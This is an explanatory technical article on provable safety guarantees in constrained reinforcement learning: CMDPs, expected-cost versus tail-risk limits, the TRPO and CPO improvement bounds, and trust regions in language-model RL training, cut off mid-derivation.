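# Provable safety guarantees for reinforcement learning under constraints

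## Constrained decision problems and what a guarantee states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do along the way. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Some movements it might try would damage the arm or the plant, or injure people nearby. The paper argues that it can be more convenient to state such limits separately than to build them into the score.

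The standard mathematical model for these problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which a single controller minimizes one cost while keeping several others under fixed limits. Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which most later work builds on. His examples came from engineering control, such as the flow of customers through a queue.

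A provable guarantee is a theorem that, if certain assumptions hold, some measure of the cost of a learning algorithm's behaviour stays within some bound. Two algorithms can both be called "provably safe" even though their theorems bound quite different things, so it helps to define the terms first.

### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $\mu$ of starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. It is called "Markov" because the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *stationary* policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action based only on the current state. A more general policy may let these probabilities depend on the whole history so far.

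A policy run from a starting state produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the return is the total reward along it. Its expected value is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later rewards count less and keeps the infinite sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at step 100 has about 37% of the weight of the same reward at step 0. When episodes have a fixed length, authors often drop the discount and add up the rewards.

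A CMDP is an MDP with cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$. Each cost has an expected total of the same form as the return, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In words: among the policies whose average total costs respect all the limits (the *feasible* policies), find one with the highest average return.

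### Why expected costs are linear in the occupancy measure

Much of the theory becomes easier when one describes a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\nu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to one, so $\nu^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The expected cost then follows in one line:

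$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)] = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,c(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

The first equality holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the steps depend on one another. The second expands each expectation, and the third swaps the order of summation. The result is linear in $\nu^\pi$ because it is a weighted sum of the entries of $\nu^\pi$ whose weights, the costs, do not depend on the policy. The same holds for the return. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the same short proof for episodes of fixed length, with a separate probability $q_h(s,a)$ for each step $h$ and no discount.

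*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes the normalizing factor $1-\gamma$ in the occupancy measure but omits $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the formulas for return and cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reader who copied the survey's linear program and set a cost limit of 25 would therefore allow an expected discounted cost of up to 2,500.

Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities. Suppose a corridor has two doors in a row, an agent incurs a cost of 1 only if it goes through both, and there is no discounting. A policy that goes through each door with probability $p$ has expected cost $p^2$. At $p = 1/2$, halfway between "never" and "always", the expected cost is 1/4, not 1/2. If the agent instead tosses one fair coin at the start and follows either "never" or "always" to the end, the occupancy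 measure is the exact average of the two policies' measures, and the expected cost is the average of their costs, 1/2.

The coin toss seems to require memory, since the agent must act at the second door on a coin it tossed before the first. It does not. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) contains a proof that some stationary policy can match the occupancy measure of any policy whatever, including policies that depend on the full history. The recipe is to divide: $\pi'(a \mid s) = \nu(s,a) / \sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$. In the corridor this means going through the first door half the time and through the second door always. The proof rests on a balance equation,

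$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \nu(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a'),$$

which equates the time spent in a state with the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from elsewhere. The original policy and its stationary copy satisfy the same equation, and for fixed action probabilities it has only one solution.

With finitely many states and actions, the non-negative solutions of the balance equations form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that policy optimization is non-convex in the policy's parameters but is a linear program in the occupancy measure. A cost limit adds one linear inequality to that program. Several convergence proofs for constrained learning depend on this hidden convexity.

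The added inequality cuts through the polytope and creates new corners, where policies may need to randomize. The same blog post gives a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay, which adds 0 to both the reward and a second score, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 1 from the second score. In the right state it can only stay, which adds 1 to both. The second score's average must not fall below zero, and only the first step counts ($\gamma = 0$). If 80% of episodes start on the left, always moving violates the constraint, and never moving gives an average reward of 0.2. Moving with probability 1/4 raises the average reward to 0.4 and brings the second score's average to exactly zero. Little randomization is enough in general, because *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a feasible problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal stationary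 policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one.

### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose that each episode lasts 100 steps and its cost is the undiscounted sum of the costs at each step. Policy A incurs one unit of cost at one uniformly random step of every episode, so every episode costs exactly 1. Policy B incurs one unit at every step of an episode with probability 0.01, and otherwise incurs no cost in that episode. Its expected cost is $0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1$. Both policies therefore satisfy a limit of 1 on expected cost, even though 1% of episodes under B cost 100.

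No choice of expected-cost limit can distinguish A from B. At each of the 100 steps, both incur a cost with probability 1/100. In a model with one state and two actions, one costly and one free, they therefore have the same occupancy measure at every step, and the same expected cost under any discounting or weighting of the steps. A third policy, which incurs a cost with probability 1/100 at each step independently, has the same occupancy measure, but its total cost exceeds 10 in about six episodes per billion. The linearity that makes CMDPs tractable comes from ignoring how costs cluster within an episode, which is the only way A and B differ.

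An expected-cost limit still bounds the probability of a high-cost episode if the total cost $C$ cannot be negative. Markov's inequality gives $\Pr(C \ge x) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/x$. With an expected cost of 1, an episode has at most a 1% chance of costing 100 or more, which is exactly the chance under Policy B.

Trained policies can behave in a similar way. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode and evaluated each trained policy for 100 episodes. On one task, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues had a mean cost of 19, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the policies achieved little of the task. The other eight combinations of algorithm and task exceeded the budget on average. Across all nine, the worst tenth of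 episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

### Putting the past into the state

Neither A nor B is a rule about the current state alone. A has to depend on whether the cost has already occurred, and B on what happened at the first step. Both become memoryless once the state includes the step number and the cost so far. An augmented state is a pair

$$x_t = (s_t, z_t), \qquad z_0 = 0, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + c(s_t,a_t),$$

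where $z_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$. The enlarged process is still Markov, since $x_t$ and the action determine the distribution of $x_{t+1}$. Policy A becomes "while $z_t = 0$, incur the cost with probability $1/(100-t)$, and afterwards never". Policy B becomes "incur it with probability 1/100 at step 0, and afterwards exactly when $z_t > 0$". Their occupancy measures now differ, because only B ever visits states with $z_t > 10$. The probability that an episode's cost exceeds 10 is the probability of ending in such a state, and it is linear in the occupancy measure of the augmented process.

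One can also track the remaining budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define $\eta_0 = d$ and $\eta_{t+1} = (\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t))/\gamma$. They prove that the discounted total cost stays within $d$ if and only if the cost at each step is at most the remaining budget $\eta_t$, which turns a condition on the whole episode into a condition on each step. The proof requires non-negative costs, so that a negative budget stays negative.

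*Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and makes the objective infinitely bad once the budget runs out, so any policy with a finite objective satisfies the limit with probability one. Implementations have to use a finite penalty instead. Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings of budget and penalty on a navigation task with many hazards, and none brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget.

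Augmentation also enlarges the problem. With unit costs and 100 steps, each original state can become up to 101 states, and with real-valued costs the new coordinate is continuous. Researchers have still used augmentation to handle several kinds of constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists almost-sure limits, limits that must hold throughout an episode, and constraints on risk.

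### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

A guarantee's usefulness depends on which quantity it bounds, when and for which policy the bound holds, with what confidence, and under which assumptions.

The constrained quantity may be the expected cost, the probability of a failure, the tail of the cost distribution, or the cost of every single run. Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations and prove relations among them. For example, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.01 on that expected number caps the failure probability at 1%. That limit may be far stricter than necessary. If policy B's costly steps are the unsafe ones, its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, but its failure probability is only 0.01. Tail measures such as value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk describe the worst share of episodes.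 Discounting also matters, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at step 0.

As for timing, a bound may hold at every step of training, on average over training, or only at the end. "On average" is the phrase to watch. Efroni and colleagues distinguish two ways to add up violations over $K$ episodes, with $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$:

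$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the limit is 1 and the policies alternate between expected costs of 0 and 2. The signed sum on the right returns to zero after every second episode, because the cautious policies cancel the reckless ones. The sum on the left grows by one every two episodes without end. A theorem that bounds only the signed sum is compatible with breaking the limit in half of all episodes.

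Such a theorem does cover the mixture policy that draws one of the $K$ policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end. By linearity, the expected cost of this mixture is the average of the $K$ expected costs. The theorem does not necessarily cover the last policy, which is often the one people deploy.

A proof may also cover a different policy from the one the code produces. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that provably keeps expected costs within their limits, note that its steps would be too small in practice, and use an approximation instead. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no theoretical safety guarantee for this algorithm.

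A guarantee's confidence level is easy to confuse with the quantity it bounds, because both can be probabilities. In the statement "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of episodes fail", the 1% refers to future runs of a fixed policy. The remaining 5% is the chance that the data the algorithm learned from were misleading, in which case the statement places no limit on how many episodes fail. It also matters whether the confidence applies to each update separately or to all of them together, because a thousand updates that are each safe with 95% confidence will probably include some that are unsafe.

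Guarantees depend heavily on their assumptions, especially when they cover safety during learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every training episode, for the policy that the agent executes in that episode. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the true dynamics differ from a known prior model by a function whose norm has a known upper bound, and that at least one policy stays below the limit with a margin under every dynamics the prior model allows. It also requires smoothness conditions.

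Vignola and colleagues point out that some prior knowledge of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Their algorithm checks each candidate policy against a finite set of sampled dynamics, and the proof can require many samples. They find empirically that far fewer samples give safe policies, but the theorem does not cover that finding. Policy B would also satisfy their constraint at a limit of 1, because the constraint applies to the expected cost.

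The main kinds of guarantee in the literature differ mostly on these questions. The last column of the table shows how each kind applies to policies A and B.

| Kind of guarantee | Question it answers | Can it separate A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement at each update | Is the new policy's expected return at least as high as the old one's, up to a stated loss? | No, it concerns the return |
| Expected-cost limit at each update | Does the average cost stay within its limit, up to a stated excess, after this update? | No |
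| Convergence | Where do the policies end up if training continues indefinitely? | Only if the constraint itself can |
| Finite-data bound | How much data gives a stated accuracy, and how much violation occurs on the way? | Only if the constraint itself can |
| Shield (a component that blocks unsafe actions) in a known model | Can any run break the rule at all? | Yes, with the rule "total cost never exceeds 10" |
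| Shield with a permitted failure probability | Is the chance of breaking the rule below a stated level? | Yes, with the same rule and a level below 1% |
| Limit on a risk measure | How costly is the worst share of episodes? | Yes, if the limit is tight enough for the chosen share |

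## Guaranteed improvement of the return at each policy update

A learning algorithm may update its policy thousands of times, and Achiam and colleagues point out that the performance of a neural-network policy can collapse after a bad update. The theorems in this section give conditions under which an update cannot lower the expected return $J(\pi)$. Guaranteeing this is difficult because the algorithm must judge the new policy from data that the old one collected.

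### Advantages and distances between policies

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage function is the difference between them,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in a given state. Its average over the policy's action probabilities is zero in every state.

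The theorems also use a measure of how far apart two policies are. The total variation distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is $D_{TV}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. It depends on the order of $p$ and $q$, but it is easier to differentiate and adds up over successive steps. By Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For example, if a policy shifts from a 50–50 choice to 60–40, the KL divergence is about 0.0204, so the total variation distance can be at most about 0.101. Its actual value is 0.1.

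### The performance difference identity

Suppose the agent follows a new policy $\pi'$ while we score each of its actions by the old policy's advantage. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)\big)\Big] = J(\pi') - J(\pi).$$

The first equality holds because $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected value of $r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')$. In the second, the value terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-V^\pi(s_0)$, whose average is $-J(\pi)$ because both policies start from the same distribution. Write $d^\pi(s) = \sum_a \nu^\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Grouping the sum by state gives the performance difference identity, which later authors credit to Sham Kakade and John Langford's 2002 paper *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

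$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

If the inner sum is non-negative in every state, the return cannot fall. But an algorithm that estimates advantages and uses a neural network will almost always make some states worse. Whether that matters depends on how often the new policy visits those states, and $d^{\pi'}$ is unknown until someone runs $\pi'$. The usual remedy is to substitute the old policy's state distribution, which gives the surrogate gain

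$$L_\pi(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

For a smoothly parameterized policy, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true gain at $\pi' = \pi$, so it is accurate for small enough steps, but it can be badly wrong for large ones. In the undiscounted two-door corridor from earlier, suppose that going through the first door now earns 1, going through the second loses 2, and the policy cannot tell the doors apart, so it goes through each with the same probability $p$. Its expected return is $p - 2p^2$. At $p = 0.1$ the agent reaches the second door in only 10% of episodes, and the surrogate keeps that figure fixed. It therefore predicts a gain of 0.54 from raising $p$ to 1, but the return would drop by 1.08. Raising $p$ to only 0.2 does improve the return, by 0.04 compared with the predicted 0.06.

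### From mixtures to arbitrary policies

Kakade and Langford dealt with this problem by limiting how much of the new policy to adopt. Their method, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy $\pi'$ with a high surrogate gain and then moves only part of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, restate the resulting bound in a slightly weaker and simpler form:

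$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s\Big|\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)\Big|.$$

The surrogate gain of the mixture grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the penalty grows with $\alpha^2$. So if $\pi'$ has any positive surrogate gain, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement.

Neural networks do not naturally produce mixtures of this kind. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of stochastic policies by letting $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between them in any state:

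$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad \alpha = \max_s D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big), \quad \epsilon = \max_{s,a}|A^\pi(s,a)|.$$

One of the two proofs of the theorem runs the old and new policies side by side with shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. At each step they choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$, so the probability that they have done so before step $t$ is at most $\alpha t$. Until they first differ, they are in the same state and the surrogate makes no error. Afterwards they may be in different states, but the new policy's average advantage is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$ in absolute value in either one, because the old policy's average advantage is zero and the new policy shifts at most $\alpha$ of the probability to other actions. The error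 at step $t$ is therefore at most $\alpha t \times 4\alpha\epsilon$. Since $\sum_t t\gamma^t = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, discounting and adding up these errors gives the penalty in the theorem.

Because $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}$, the same bound holds with penalty $C \max_s D_{KL}$, where $C = 4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. This leads to an algorithm that never lowers the return. At each update, choose the policy that maximizes

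$$M(\pi') = L_\pi(\pi') - C\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Keeping the old policy gives $M(\pi) = 0$, since both terms vanish. The maximum of $M$ is therefore at least zero, and so is the true gain, which is at least $M(\pi')$. The argument also works for a restricted class of policies, as long as the class contains the current one. The guarantee does not imply that the policies approach the best one, because an algorithm that stopped changing its policy would also satisfy it.

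### How small the guaranteed steps are

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum advantage of 1, the penalty constant is $4 \times 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39{,}600$. The surrogate gain is at most $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 200\alpha$, which it reaches only if every state offers the largest possible improvement. Even then, the gain exceeds the penalty of $39{,}600\,\alpha^2$ only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.005, so the theorem cannot guarantee improvement for an update that moves more than about half a percent of the action probability in even one state. The best guaranteed gain in this ideal case is about 0.25 per update. If the available improvement is a tenth as large, the guaranteed gain shrinks a hundredfold, to 0.0025. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps based on the theoretical constant would be very small in practice.

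### Replacing the worst state with an average

The penalty depends on the state where the two policies differ most. In a large problem nobody can find that state, and the agent may never visit it. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced the maximum with an average over the states that the old policy visits, and Achiam and colleagues built their 2017 paper on the result:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\big], \qquad \epsilon' = \max_s\Big|\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a)\Big|.$$

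The key step in the proof is a limit on how far the state distribution can move:

$$\sum_s |d^{\pi'}(s) - d^\pi(s)| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\big].$$

The new policy's state distribution can only start to diverge from the old one's when the new policy acts differently in a state that the old one visits. Each such departure affects at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted steps. The penalty is the shift in the distribution multiplied by the largest average advantage, $\epsilon'$. An algorithm can estimate the average distance between the policies from data it already has, but $\epsilon'$ is still a maximum over all states.

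The average looks easier to work with, but it requires care with $\epsilon'$. Small steps are worthwhile because $\epsilon'$ shrinks to zero as the new policy approaches the old one. In his algorithm, Achiam replaces it with the fixed number $\epsilon = \max_{s,a}|A^\pi(s,a)|$. The surrogate gain is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance, while the penalty becomes $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the same distance. At any discount factor above 1/2 the penalty is larger, so the best choice is always to keep the old policy, which satisfies the guarantee of non-decreasing returns without any learning. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 99 times the largest possible gain.

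The more useful consequence concerns updates that carry no penalty at all. Suppose an algorithm maximizes the surrogate gain among all policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. This set of policies is the trust region. The current policy belongs to it and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the chosen policy's surrogate gain is at least zero. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and the bound becomes

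$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This limits how much one update can lower the return but does not guarantee an improvement, and at usual settings the limit is vacuous. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon' = 1$, it allows the return to fall by 1,400, while the performance difference identity shows that no update can lower it by more than $\epsilon'/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The trust-region limit is tighter than this only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005.

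### What the practical algorithm gives up

The algorithm that people know as TRPO departs from the theorem in three main ways.

| In the theorem | In practical TRPO | What the change gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty of $C$ times the divergence | A fixed limit $\delta$ on the divergence | The promise that the return never falls |
| The largest divergence in any state | The average over states the old policy visits | The original bound, which needs control in every state |
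| Exact advantages | Estimates from sampled trajectories | Certainty that the surrogate gain is what the algorithm thinks it is |

The average-divergence bound partly justifies the second change, because it supports an average constraint, though only with the loose limit above. Schulman and colleagues adopted the average because constraining every state separately is impractical, and they report similar experimental results with either version.

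Estimation errors are harder to correct. Achiam shows that the average-divergence bound still holds with estimated advantages if $2c(s)$ is added to the penalty on the distance in each state, where $c(s)$ is the largest estimation error over the actions in that state. But $c(s)$ cannot be known without the true advantages. The correction also does not cover the error from replacing an average over states with a finite sample. Other methods use recorded data to certify improvement with a stated confidence.

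Schulman and colleagues still found that TRPO tended to improve steadily on simulated swimming, hopping and walking and on Atari games. These results support the algorithm and suggest that the theorem's worst case is rare, but they do not prove that the theorem holds for steps of the size TRPO takes.

### Trust regions in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models, and the theory applies in principle. The policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A response of $T$ tokens receives one reward at the end. The reward is not discounted ($\gamma = 1$), so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is infinite and the original bound is useless.

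Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived replacements for responses of limited length. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the sampled token at step $t$ divided by the old one, let $\xi$ be the largest absolute reward, and let the surrogate gain be $L = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R\sum_t(\rho_t - 1)]$. Their two bounds are

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ge L-2\xi T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ge L-4\xi\,\bar D,$$

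where $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between next-token distributions in any state, and $\bar D$ is the expected sum of these distances along a response.

Qi and colleagues describe the second bound as tighter for long responses, but it can never guarantee an improvement. The average absolute value of $\rho_t - 1$ is twice the total variation distance, so $L$ is at most $2\xi\bar D$, which is half the penalty. The bound can therefore only limit how much the return falls. The first bound can guarantee an improvement, but only if $\alpha$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For a response of 4,096 tokens, this means that no next-token distribution may shift by more than about 0.024%.

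*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) tightens such bounds. For a reward between 0 and 1 and a response of 4,096 tokens, each with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677. Because KL divergences add up over the tokens, Pinsker's inequality implies that the shift in the distribution of texts grows with the square root of the number of tokens, which lowers the error bound to 35. If the KL divergence of the whole response is only 0.01, the bound falls to 8.2, and a direct limit on the total variation distances lowers it to 4.1.

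They call the result the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses, but their figure of 4.1 assumes that the old and new distributions over whole responses are within 0.05 of each other in total variation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward then cannot change by more than 0.05 in either direction. Certifying an improvement would require a surrogate gain above 4.1, about 80 times the largest possible gain in expected reward.

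The algorithms used in practice do not enforce these conditions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method, is a simplification of TRPO that checks only the sampled token. Once the ratio $\rho_t$ leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. Qi and colleagues show why this ratio is a poor measure of the distance between the old and new policies. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although hardly any probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the update, although 19% of the probability has moved. Their alternative, DPPO, blocks an update that pushes the sampled ratio further from one if the estimated distance between the two distributions exceeds a threshold. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026)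 notes that such masks test closeness better but still take the direction of the update from PPO's sampled ratio.

Experiments support staying close to the old policy. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. Training also collapsed when they measured distance from a recomputed version of the old policy. The theorem requires the distance from the policy that produced the data, and the recomputed version differs from it because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. They stabilized one unstable method by blocking only the updates that lowered a token's probability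 by more than 0.5 after a poor response, which made up at most 0.5% of updates.

A threshold of 0.5 is about 2,000 times the largest shift the first bound allows at 4,096 tokens. So the experiments show that very large shifts are harmful, which is a much weaker claim than the theorem's.

Later work has tried to bring the algorithms closer to the theory. In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that a change in an early token affects everything after it. Their method, CPPO, sets stricter thresholds for early tokens and also limits the average shift so far. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it averaged 54.8% on three years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 49.2% for DPPO and 38.2% for GRPO, a common variant of PPO. Performance fell when they randomly reassigned the same thresholds to different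 positions on a smaller model, which supports their explanation.

Their bound is also tighter, but its penalty is still very large. For their post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, they use a token threshold of 0.15, a budget of 0.015 and a minimum weight of 0.8. With 8,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the penalty is about 360,000, compared with 2.9 million for a uniform threshold of 0.15.

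In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend TRPO's bound to a broad family of divergences and use that family to design new clipping rules. Their best rule raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 27.7 to 41.5 on mathematics and from 52.4 to 59.7 on coding, compared with GRPO. However, they chose the size of each trust region to match PPO's customary lower limit of 0.8 rather than deriving it from the theorem. With PPO's single-sample check, two of their four divergences produced the same clipping range and therefore identical results.

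A further gap between all these masks and the bounds is that a mask removes terms from the training objective but leaves the distance between the two policies unchanged, as Li and colleagues point out for masks on single tokens. Their own method discards whole responses in which any token exceeds the threshold. They acknowledge that there is nothing to discard if the theorem's condition holds everywhere, and that the bound does not apply if the condition fails. They therefore treat the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic and recommend keeping it above 70%, although even one rejection means that the condition has failed. Their main experiment used a KL threshold of 0.05, 500 times the value in their worked example. Training was more stable than with PPO's clipping, but in the comparison by Mao and colleagues this method scored only 20.3% on the 30-billion-parameter model.

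A guarantee for the trained policy may not cover the deployed one, because operators often compress a model before deploying it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* that removing 20% of the channels in certain layers nearly eliminated an agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping task. They extended TRPO's bound to policies under random disturbances. An update improves the disturbed policy with probability at least $1-\beta$ if the guaranteed average gain is at least $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ times the standard deviation of the gain. For 95% probability, the required gain is about 4.4 standard deviations, in addition to TRPO's original penalty.

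### Why a rising return can hide a rising cost

The guarantees so far apply only to the return $J(\pi)$, so they don't cover anything the reward leaves out. For example, if a delivery robot is rewarded only for speed, an update that makes it faster but doubles its collisions is still the kind of improvement the theorem guarantees.

Adding a penalty for collisions to the reward only partly helps, because the guarantee covers the total return. Suppose the penalty is 10 per collision. An update raises the robot's average reward before penalties from 100 to 103 per episode and its average number of collisions from 0.1 to 0.3. The return rises from 99 to 100, so the update counts as an improvement even though collisions have tripled. To rule this out, collisions must be treated as a separate cost and the bound applied to that cost directly, which limits how much its expected value can rise in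 a single update.

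## Keeping expected costs within limits at every update

The bound on how much an update can lower the return has a counterpart for how much it can raise an expected cost. Achiam and colleagues built Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on this second bound, and presented CPO as the first policy search method to guarantee near-satisfaction of constraints throughout training for any class of policies, including neural networks. In practice, people run an approximation of the update in the theorem, and its guarantee is much weaker.

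### The update that provably respects the limits

Putting the cost $c$ in place of the reward in the advantage and the surrogate gain gives the cost advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$ and the surrogate cost change $L^c_\pi(\pi')$, which predicts how much the expected cost will change. The true cost can exceed this prediction because the new policy visits different states, but only by a limited amount:

$$J_c(\pi') \le J_c(\pi) + L^c_\pi(\pi') + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\big], \qquad \epsilon_c = \max_s\Big|\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)A_c^\pi(s,a)\Big|.$$

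Pinsker's inequality turns the last term into $\beta\sqrt{\bar D}$, where $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence and $\beta = \sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$. The theoretical update maximizes the surrogate gain minus its own penalty, subject to

$$J_c(\pi_k) + L^c_{\pi_k}(\pi) + \beta\sqrt{\bar D(\pi,\pi_k)} \le d.$$

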